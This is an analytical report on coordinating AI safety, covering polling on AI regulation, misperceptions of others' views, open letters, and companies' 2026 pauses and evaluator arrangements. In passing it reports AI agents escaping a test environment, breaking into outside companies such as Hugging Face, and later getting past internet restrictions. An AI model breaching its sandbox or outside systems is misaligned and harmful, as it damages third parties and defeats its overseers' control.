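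A warning can be worth acting on even if it turns out to be false. If a safety measure costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking whenever the chance of that loss is greater than C/L. A measure that costs 1% of the loss it would prevent is therefore worth taking even if 95% of such warnings are false. Few people reason this way after five years without the predicted harm, and even those who do may suspect that everyone else has stopped taking the warnings seriously. A developer that still believes in the danger would then expect less restraint from its rivals, and might rush for that reason alone.

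The way a forecaster states a warning can limit the damage from false alarms. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes wrong. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often participants followed the advice. When the forecast included the probability of freezing, they followed the advice more often and made better decisions. For AI, this suggests publishing a probability for each year instead of a single date. A forecaster who gave 2027 a 20 percent chance has little to explain if the event doesn't happen that year, but readers who remember only "2027" will be less likely to listen in 2028.

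## What does the public want and expect, and does it know that others agree?

The American public wants more oversight of AI than there is now. Legislators who hope to rely on that support also need to know how much voters care about oversight, and voters who think few people share their view may never mention it.

### What Americans want

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. Sixty-five percent said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 26 percent said about the right amount, and 8 percent said too much. Pessimism explains some of this, since only 17 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years. But even among those who expected a very positive effect, 43 percent said the government had done too little.

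The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults between 18 and 29 June. Its report, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), reports that 89 percent wanted companies to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems, and 89 percent wanted independent reviewers to examine those systems. Eighty-one percent thought the government should be able to block the release of a system found to pose a risk.

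*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a third poll, by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stricter rules. The poll surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, drawn from online panels that people choose to join. When asked whether government review of the most capable models should be required or voluntary, 65 percent chose required and 22 percent voluntary. The order that Trump called off in May would have made testing voluntary, so on this evidence most voters wanted a stricter policy than the one he found too strict. Among voters under 35, only half preferred required review.

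All three polls ended before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so they cannot show how the public reacted to that attack.

Democrats and Republicans differed by no more than four points on any of Verasight's three measures. On Annenberg's question the gap was 24 points, with 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans saying "too little." Annenberg asked people to judge what the government had done while Trump was president, so opinions of Trump probably influenced some answers. Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris, his opponent in 2024, would have handled eight issues better than he had. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would have, and that 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight. Americans are less divided by party over AI than over immigration or inflation, but the divide over AI could easily grow.

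Americans are also suspicious of AI companies that call for regulation. Only 9 percent of Verasight's respondents thought the companies' proposals were genuine attempts to protect the public, while 43 percent thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. Verasight also asked whether respondents trusted the US government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, at a time when the two were in a public dispute. Thirty percent chose the government, 14 percent chose Anthropic, and more than half chose neither. If a company announces a pause to reassure the public, many people may therefore take it for marketing.

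### How the question changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute made many of its respondents choose between two policies and varied the alternative to a given policy. The results show how much a policy's support can depend on the alternative.

| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Required safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Required safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
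| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| A ban on local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| A ban on local data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

When asked about banning AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, 63 percent of voters supported the ban in one question and only 21 percent in another, so campaigners on either side could truthfully cite a favourable figure. The wording of the ban was the same in both questions. Support for a data centre ban, also worded the same way in two questions, fell by 19 points when the alternative included guardrails.

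The descriptions of the options also affect the result. The institute described the required standards as preventing people from using AI to make biological weapons and preventing AI from escaping human control, while the no-regulation option put all the responsibility for illegal activity on users. Few people would choose no regulation after reading that description of the standards, so 78 percent is probably near the top of the range. The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and a majority favoured it each time. Support ranged from 59 percent, for national-security testing, to 78 percent, depending partly on how the institute asked.

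Support was higher still, between 82 and 86 percent, when the institute asked voters whether they agreed with a single statement, such as that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. People tend to agree with a statement that sounds reasonable, especially when they don't have to give anything up. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a report by the firm Bryson Gillette on the 2025 poll it ran for the Future of Life Institute, contains an example. Among respondents who worked in AI, 52 percent supported unrestricted development. Even more of them supported heavily regulated development, the most popular approach in that group, so at least a few must have supported both.

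Two polls from 2023 differ in a similar way. In the Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, 49 percent of respondents said AI development was too fast and 30 percent said the pace was fine. The AI Policy Institute reported the same year that 72 percent of Americans preferred to slow development down. Some people who are fine with the current pace may still choose "slower" when asked whether to slow down or speed up. The polls also used different samples, so wording may not explain the whole 23-point gap.

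Support for a measure may also depend on who proposes it. Verasight asked about a plan to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund, and told a random half of its respondents that the plan came from Senator Bernie Sanders. Support was 69 percent without his name and 64 percent with it, a difference that could be chance with samples of this size. The drop among Republicans, from 59 to 48 percent, is harder to dismiss as chance. A safety measure that most people like could lose some support once people associate it with a politician they dislike.

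### Support and priority

People can support a measure in a poll without giving anything up, but voting for a candidate because of it may mean passing over another candidate with a better plan for food prices.

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle came closer to measuring priorities in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026) by asking about importance. They surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 through a panel run by the research organisation RAND. Respondents rated from one to ten how important it was that "a responsible entity" monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. Forty-eight percent gave it a ten, and 78 percent gave it a six or higher. But 72 percent also gave a six or higher to the United States leading the world in AI.

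At least half of the respondents must have rated both goals highly, because 78% and 72% add up to 150%. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents saw little conflict between competing and cooperating in 2018, and many Americans apparently still don't. The two goals conflict when a safety test would delay an American release by three months. We can't tell from separate ratings which goal people would then prefer, so a president who cancels the test and a senator who demands it could both claim public support.

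These ratings also don't show where AI ranks among other concerns. Someone might rate AI oversight, hospitals, schools and rents all at ten, and then vote based on rents. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 74 percent expected AI to become a more important political issue, but people can expect that without intending to change their own vote.

Americans are less sure who should oversee AI. Sargent and colleagues asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable systems, and the most common answer was "none of the above." The researchers treat this answer as having no opinion, though some respondents may have meant that they trusted nobody on the list. Among those who chose an institution or arrangement, more than half picked a partnership, either among several countries or between government and business.

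Support for a multinational partnership rose with concern about safety. In the study's statistical model, each extra point on the ten-point scale for monitoring raised the odds of choosing such a partnership over "none of the above" by about 23 percent. Each extra point for American leadership raised those odds by about 18 percent, but it also raised the odds of choosing each of the other options over "none of the above." So wanting America to lead does not seem to make people reject international oversight. It is harder to win support for particular proposals. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 55 percent supported coordinating with allies on standards and 26 percent opposed it, one of the weakest results among the measures tested.

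### Europe and China

Comparisons with Europe are difficult because Europeans already live under a law on AI. A German who calls the current rules adequate may want stricter rules than an American who says the government has done too little. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical study of European survey answers, partly supports this. Respondents' views on whether existing EU regulation was appropriate were among the best predictors of their support for legal requirements, and political ideology seemed to matter mostly through those views. People who followed AI news knew more about the EU's rules, but support for regulation was more closely related to trust and perceived risk. The study is correlational, so it cannot show that one belief causes another.

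People in China seem much more optimistic about AI than Americans are. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 percent of respondents in China said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States and 40 percent in Canada. The Chinese respondents were surveyed online and were more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and some may have hesitated to criticise a technology that their government promotes. People can also be optimistic about AI products and still want strict tests, so an American official could not conclude from the 83 percent figure that the Chinese public would oppose safety measures.

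### Wanting one thing and expecting another

In the Future of Life Institute's poll, Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 about "superhuman AI," meaning systems far better than the best humans at almost every mental task. Sixty-four percent did not want companies to develop it under current conditions. This figure includes 30 percent who thought nobody should ever develop it. The rest would accept it only after somebody had confirmed it was safe and controllable. But 67 percent expected it to be developed anyway, and only 23 percent thought the government or technical obstacles would prevent it.

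At least 31 percent of respondents held both views, since 64 percent and 67 percent add up to 131 percent. The true share is probably higher. Half of respondents also expected developers to build "expert-level AI," the less powerful kind in the survey, with minimal safeguards.

The survey may have encouraged this expectation. Before giving their predictions, respondents read that several companies had said they intended to build superhuman AI and that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Someone who had never thought about the subject might reasonably have concluded that superhuman AI was coming.

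Bryson Gillette also tested what respondents knew about current AI. Among the quarter who did best, 77 percent expected superhuman AI to be developed, compared with 54 percent of those who did worst. The high scorers were also more likely to consider possible human extinction a good reason not to build it, by 79 percent to 48 percent. If opponents who expect it to be built anyway are less likely to write to a legislator or join a protest, the best-informed opponents may be the hardest to mobilise.

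People can have different reasons for expecting something they do not want. One opponent may think that companies will ignore the public however many people object, so telling her that most of the country agrees with her would not change her expectation much. Another may think that hardly anyone else objects, and the same information could change his expectation a great deal. Bryson Gillette's report doesn't distinguish between these two reasons.

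### Do people know what others think?

To find the second kind of person, a pollster would have to ask people both what they think about an AI safety measure and what share of the country they think agrees with them. Nobody seems to have done this with a representative sample of any country's public. It is therefore unknown whether pluralistic ignorance keeps people quiet about AI, and the nearest evidence comes from other subjects.

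The best evidence on whether people know that others agree with them concerns climate policy. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 American adults to estimate how many Americans supported various policies. They compared these estimates with national polls from the same year that described the policies in the same words. These are four of their results.

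| | Actual share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Support renewable energy projects on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Support a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, returned through tax breaks | 67% | 37% |
| Support the Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |
| Worry about climate change | 66% | 43% |

About eight or nine in ten respondents guessed too low on each question. Republicans guessed lower than Democrats, but both groups put support below half. People were no better at guessing opinion in their own state, so distance from the rest of the country doesn't fully explain the error. Sparkman and colleagues found that people tended to guess lower if they lived in more conservative places or followed conservative news, though they call this evidence preliminary.

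In research on congressional staff, many underestimated support in their own districts for limits on carbon pollution. A politician who relies on such staff could vote against a measure that most constituents want, and constituents might then take the vote as evidence that the measure is unpopular.

A team of psychologists found the same pattern for policies to protect future generations. In July 2024 they asked 1,000 American adults about 20 of them, including an official tool to help Congress assess how laws would affect future generations. Support ranged from 70 to 87 percent. A few weeks later they asked another 1,000 adults to guess those figures, and the average guesses were 28 to 46 percentage points too low. Most of these policies have attracted far less partisan conflict than climate change, so party politics can hardly be the only reason people underestimate support.

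The psychologists suggest one explanation. When a popular measure never becomes law, people may find it more comfortable to assume that the public does not want it than to conclude that their political system isn't working. The psychologists did not test this idea, but it could apply to AI. Americans who saw Congress pass no law on AI safety might decide that voters had never asked for one.

It is also unclear what policymakers think their colleagues believe about AI. In surveys from 2022 and 2023, most American local policymakers supported government oversight of AI, and Republicans moved towards majority support between the two years. Many policymakers felt poorly informed about AI. Officials who are unsure what to think may look for guidance from colleagues who may be just as unsure.

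### What AI researchers thought of each other

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) surveyed 327 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field of AI that produced chatbots. For each of about 30 statements, the researchers said whether they agreed and then guessed what percentage of their colleagues would. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and reached about 5 percent of the researchers who qualified. Most were academics, and more than half were in the United States.

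Researchers guessed their colleagues' views on AGI fairly accurately. Fifty-eight percent agreed that AGI should be an important concern for NLP researchers, and 57 percent thought recent work was a significant step towards it. They predicted a similar split among their colleagues. Michael and colleagues point out that publishing the survey changed the situation slightly, because researchers who already knew that AGI was controversial could now know that their colleagues knew it too.

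Thirty-six percent of respondents agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some of those who disagreed said they would have agreed with a milder statement, so the share with serious worries was probably larger.

The statement most relevant to safety measures was that governments should regulate the development and deployment of NLP systems. Forty-one percent of respondents agreed, and the average guess of that share was accurate. But 31 percent guessed that fewer than a fifth of their colleagues would agree, so others must have guessed too high. Each researcher acts on her own guess, so one who thinks that nine in ten colleagues oppose regulation may not sign a letter in favour of it, even if the average guess is accurate.

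On other subjects the guesses were further off.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| The main ethical problems come down to data quality and accuracy | 25% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some real sense | 51% | 49% |
| Releasing a system that people can easily misuse is unethical | 59% | 57% |
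| Ethics can sometimes conflict with scientific progress | 74% | 59% |
| The field should draw more on neighbouring disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on standard performance tests | 88% | 65% |

The first result could have affected what researchers worked on. They thought nearly half of their colleagues believed in the power of scale, but only about one in six did. A young researcher with doubts about scale might have kept quiet and joined a project to build a larger model.

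Later surveys asked AI researchers about danger but didn't ask them to guess each other's views. The research group AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and half of respondents put it at 5 percent or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the framing of that question. Between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how AI Impacts worded the question.

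Survey results also depend on who answers. One reader of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* comments that the leaders of AI safety organisations are selected for high concern. Someone who spends all day with them could easily overestimate how worried the rest of the field is, while an engineer on a product team could underestimate it.

### Is the underestimate real?

People who don't know a percentage tend to guess near the middle. This alone would make them underestimate support for popular views and overestimate support for unpopular ones, even if they had no particular misconception about their neighbours. Michael and colleagues raise this possibility, and their figures fit it well. In the table above, the actual shares range over 71 percentage points, while the average guesses all lie within 18. The survey format may have narrowed the range of guesses slightly, because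 respondents chose from five bands and the researchers counted even the lowest band as 10 percent.

However, a drift towards the middle cannot explain all of the climate results. If every respondent had answered 50 percent, the average guess for the carbon tax would have been 17 points too low, but it was about 30 points too low. That leaves 13 points unexplained for the carbon tax, 12 for the Green New Deal and 7 for renewable energy on public land. Sparkman and colleagues noticed that guesses clustered around 25 percent as well as 50, while few people chose 75, which would have been much closer. A preference for round numbers would not explain why people chose 25 over 75.

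How people understood the question may explain some of the remaining gap. A carbon tax supporter who guesses that 40 percent of Americans agree with her may think that 30 percent oppose the tax and the rest have no opinion. She has underestimated support, but she doesn't think she is outnumbered. The future-generations survey has a related weakness, because its six-point scale had no neutral option. People with no real view had to choose a side, and the psychologists counted "somewhat support" as support. People guessing the level of support may have been thinking only of those who really wanted the policies. The psychologists also acknowledge that they worded some policies in general or idealistic terms and left out possible trade-offs.

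If Americans guess about AI as they do about climate policy, they probably underestimate support for outside testing, but nobody knows by how much. A pollster could distinguish a real misconception from a general tendency to guess towards the middle by including an unpopular proposal. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch, and 16 percent wanted to bar states from regulating AI. If people guessed 60 percent for the first and 40 percent for the second, they would only be guessing towards the middle. If they guessed 40 percent for both, they would be underestimating support for safety measures in particular. The pollster should also ask people which side they think has more supporters, since that may influence a nervous legislator more than the exact percentage.

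Even an error caused entirely by drift could have consequences. Suppose an engineer thinks half of her colleagues would support delaying a launch, when 80 percent would. It makes little difference to the launch whether she based her estimate on something she read or chose 50 as a safe guess, but it does matter whether she believes it. Someone who makes up a figure for a pollster may never have acted on it, and correcting it would then change only their next poll answer.

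### Does telling people the truth change anything?

The psychologists who studied future generations tried to correct the mistake. They asked 796 Americans online to guess how many people supported ten of the policies, and the average guess was close to 50 percent. Half of the participants then saw bar charts of the actual figures, and everyone guessed again. Among those who saw the charts, the average guess rose from 52 to 76 percent, which shows that they had read the charts and largely believed them.

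The participants' own support also rose. On a scale from one to six, where four meant "somewhat support," those who had seen the charts averaged 5.03 and the others 4.71. The change was modest, and most participants were already in favour. The psychologists measured support in the same session, and participants did not have to pay for the policies, argue for them or vote. Some may simply have shifted their answers towards what they had just learned was normal.

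*What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* reports a larger test with weaker results, a study of 3,653 adults in 11 countries. People in all 11 underestimated the share of their compatriots who held pro-climate views, by between 7.5 points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. Telling participants the true figure had little effect. The only sign of one was a slight increase in their willingness to express their own views on climate, which was so small that the true effect could have been zero.

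Most people had probably made up their minds about climate change long before the study, but had seldom thought about a tool for assessing how laws affect future generations. That may be why the correction changed opinions about the tool but hardly changed them about climate change. Opinions on AI are perhaps less settled than those on climate change but more settled than those on the tool. Corrections may therefore still affect what people say they support, but neither study gives much reason to expect people to act differently.

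Coordination would benefit more from a greater willingness to speak than from slightly more favorable opinions. When an engineer says in a meeting that a model needs more testing, everyone else in the room gets evidence about what their colleagues think, so a small change in one person could in principle affect many others. But the evidence that corrections make people more willing to speak is the weak result from the climate study, and it comes from members of the public, who didn't risk delaying a launch or losing their jobs by speaking.

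Correcting people's beliefs about what others think can also discourage them. In one survey, 64 percent did not want superhuman AI under current conditions, but 67 percent expected it anyway. Opponents who saw both figures would learn that many people agree with them but that most expect them to lose, which might leave them less hopeful than before. Some people also overestimate how many others agree with them. An NLP researcher who thought in 2022 that most of her colleagues wanted regulation would have learned from the survey of NLP researchers that only 41 percent did.

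In the future-generations experiment, the half of participants who saw the charts viewed them individually online, so they had no reason to think most Americans had learned the same thing.

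## Can public statements and visible incidents turn private worry into joint action?

People who have signed an open letter, or are considering it, can see who else has signed. Whether signatures lead to joint action depends on how many others each person wants alongside them before acting, and on whether signing commits the signatories to anything.

### How one person can stop a crowd

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Each person has a *threshold*, the number of others who must join before they will. One person has a threshold of 0, another 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. One rioter is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, two are enough for the next, and so on until all 100 have joined.

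If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first window would still break, but nobody would join the lone rioter. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, and a pollster who interviewed both crowds beforehand would find them nearly identical. So an open letter that prompts no wider action is poor evidence that few people share the worry, and a sudden wave of support is equally poor evidence that many people have changed their minds.

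The economist Timur Kuran explained why such waves surprise even the people in them. When honesty is risky, people say what is safe instead of what they think, which he called *preference falsification*. East Germans who praised their government in public made it look stronger to one another. Protests in Leipzig grew from a few thousand people in late September 1989 to about 70,000 on 9 October, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Each person who marched made it safer for others to join, and nobody could have known in advance how many would.

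Engineers and chief executives have thresholds too, but each person's threshold depends on what they are asked to do. An engineer might sign a letter once fifty colleagues have signed, yet refuse to stop work unless the whole industry stops. A letter can therefore gather signatures at every AI company without anyone stopping work.

### Open letters, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to heise online's *Skynet scenario*, and the total eventually reached tens of thousands. The signatures showed that many prominent people were worried, but they gave readers little information about what the leading developers would do, because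 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

No company paused, and Musk announced a new AI company of his own in July 2023. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks the companies carried on because none could be confident that the others would pause too. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, instead writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. If that was Anthropic's reason, it would have carried on even if it had been certain that OpenAI would stop. Neither writer offers evidence from inside the companies at the time, and each could be right about different companies.

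In May 2023 the heads of all three companies signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center explains that people can find it hard to voice such concerns, which is the problem Kuran describes, and that it wants to "create common knowledge" of how many experts share them, which is Chwe's remedy. After signing, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each knew that the other two would say this in public, and that they knew the same of him. Scientists at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed.

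But the sentence contained no safety measure. Alder's chief executive can know that Birch's chief executive is frightened and still expect Birch to release on schedule. The statement did give its signatories something to cite, and Amodei (2023) mentioned it to a Senate subcommittee that July. He then advised the senators to address such distant risks indirectly, by dealing with more imminent ones. Anthropic noted with approval that more than 16 companies had committed to safety and security plans before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Governments had organised those commitments, so they are weak evidence that the statement changed anyone's conduct.

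In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The signatories ranged from Wozniak and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, so worried people on the left and right could see that some on the other side shared their concern. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, and none of those companies stopped their work. By November 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The bill resembles the statement, but that doesn't show that the statement led to it.

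### What warnings of extinction do to the public

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, as some critics think. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that the catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but not less alert to present harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

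This is strong evidence about what readers worry about, at least for a short time after a few headlines, but weaker evidence about what legislators do. A parliamentary committee has limited meeting time, so the more it spends on superintelligence, the less it has for biased hiring software. An experiment on individual readers wouldn't measure this trade-off.

Other critics doubt that such warnings move people at all. In the message test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, extinction did worst in every demographic group. Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues, who ran the test, also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 letters, and that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth,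 and find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They work for advocacy and campaigning organisations and were looking for messages that would mobilise people.

Their results are evidence against using a statement on extinction to get people to protest or write to legislators. They are weaker evidence on whether it can help a few hundred researchers and executives learn about each other, which was closer to the Center for AI Safety's aim. The researchers also cite a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and is thought to have affected both opinion and policy. They attribute its success to viewers' knowledge of Hiroshima and memories of the Second World War. If so, a visible AI accident might make later warnings easier to grasp.

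### The summer of 2026

In an essay published on 4 June 2026 about AI systems that build their successors, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This told its rivals roughly what its threshold was. Fortune (2026) reports the condition as agreement among several well-resourced labs in several countries. A person in Granovetter's crowd who announces a threshold of 99 gives the others useful information but doesn't start anything. Some readers drew a different lesson from the essay, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days earlier.

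On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. The breach had advantages over any letter as a public signal, because everyone heard about it at about the same time and the company with the most to lose confirmed it. Rivals also learned that OpenAI would stop training, at least temporarily, after a serious enough scare.

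But other companies could conclude only that OpenAI was careless. Alder would then see no need to change its own testing, and would trust Birch less. Amodei warned against this interpretation, pointing out that similar, less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. He argued that every frontier company should behave as if the breach had happened to it. Anthropic's disclosure of its own incidents made his argument more persuasive, since a company has little reason to invent incidents that embarrass it.

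A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier." MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes their request that the US government support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the signatories wanted the means to slow down if that became necessary, not an immediate slowdown.

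The letter looks like one of Kuran's waves, in which people voice hidden worries once enough of their colleagues have spoken. However, signing it was less risky than joining most protests. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, senior executives signed, and the company published an endorsement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. An engineer's signature on a letter her chief executive has approved is therefore weak evidence of what she would do against his wishes. Earlier in the year, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI had taken a greater risk. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that they urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, while both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon.

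Even so, "Pacing the Frontier" showed each worried employee that people at rival companies shared her concern and also thought no company could step back alone. A survey inside her own company could not have shown her this.

### An offer and a match

On 12 September Amodei proposed to "pace the frontier" in three steps. In the first, every frontier developer would host *embedded evaluators*, outside experts with access much like an employee's, who would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and would report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. The second step, common safety standards and limits on progress among companies in democracies, and the third, coordination with authoritarian governments, both required other parties to agree.

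Altman replied that he agreed and that OpenAI would take in evaluators too. This is the clearest case in the sequence of one public act prompting another. Anthropic behaved as if its threshold for admitting evaluators was 0, and OpenAI as if its threshold was 1. Musk also endorsed the proposal, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. He and Amodei used the same words for rather different plans, so anyone counting endorsements would have overestimated how much they agreed.

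The two governments that mattered most did not add their endorsements. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins," and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI.

On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord involved four more companies than the exchange between Amodei and Altman, but auditors could have far less access than employees.

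Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the access falls short of what Altman promised. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord may therefore have done harm as well as good, because it gave OpenAI a lower standard to meet than Altman's pledge, and one that the president had endorsed.

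### What the companies had done by December

In a sequel published on 30 November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed *pretraining* its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also planned to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

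The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused training for a second time in September, after an agent got past its internet restrictions. The table separates what companies did alone from what they said they would do only with others.

| Measure | Did it depend on others? | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training after incidents | No | Done in the summer and again in September |
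| Anthropic gives METR employee-like access | No | Under way since October |
| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model | No | Start moved from November to January |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models to improve later ones | No | Announced as a trial |
| OpenAI matches Anthropic's offer on evaluators | Promised in reply to Anthropic | Four agreements signed, with narrower access |
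| Six companies work with outside auditors or evaluators | They signed together | Anthropic and OpenAI had started |
| Anthropic slows or pauses if other frontier developers verifiably do | Yes | No joint pause |
| Companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of AI | Yes | No agreement |
| The United States and China agree on such limits | Yes | A channel for reporting incidents, but no limits |

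The companies had made several sacrifices on their own, and one had partly matched another's offer to give outsiders access. But no company had yet slowed down in response to a rival's agreement to do the same.

OpenAI published its own proposals, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the day of Amodei's sequel. They offer a starting point for shared safety standards. The company had also released figures for its models' *perplexity* over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so rivals can use the figures to judge how fast OpenAI's models are improving. That might help companies agree on a pace, but it also lets each of them see how close the race is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this knowledge usually makes a race more dangerous.

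### Did the statements cause any of this?

The dates might look much the same if each company had acted purely for its own reasons. Crediting the public statements would require evidence that a company did something it would not otherwise have done. The best candidate is OpenAI's pledge on evaluators, which followed Amodei's within days at most and copied its main term. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman as saying that pacing had been "a primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. OpenAI had also just had the most embarrassing security failure in the industry. Amodei's offer probably influenced the timing and terms of OpenAI's pledge, but OpenAI might have invited outsiders in anyway.

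Fear of lawsuits could explain some of the caution. A company that has paused after an accident and let experts inspect its work can more easily show that it took reasonable care. This explanation fits OpenAI's pause after the breach quite well, but it is less convincing for the decision to let in evaluators, because any failures they publish could be used as evidence against the company. Fear of lawsuits also wouldn't explain why OpenAI promised to adopt Anthropic's measure so soon after Anthropic announced it.

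Expected regulation is a better explanation for the accord, which the White House convened. It may also explain part of Anthropic's conduct. The company had backed bills in California, New York and Illinois, and The Decoder reports that Amodei then called for compulsory testing, with an agency able to block dangerous models much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards following the law he wants. A company loses less by starting early if it expects rules to bind everyone soon. But it is then acting on an expectation about its rivals, so regulation is partly a way to coordinate.

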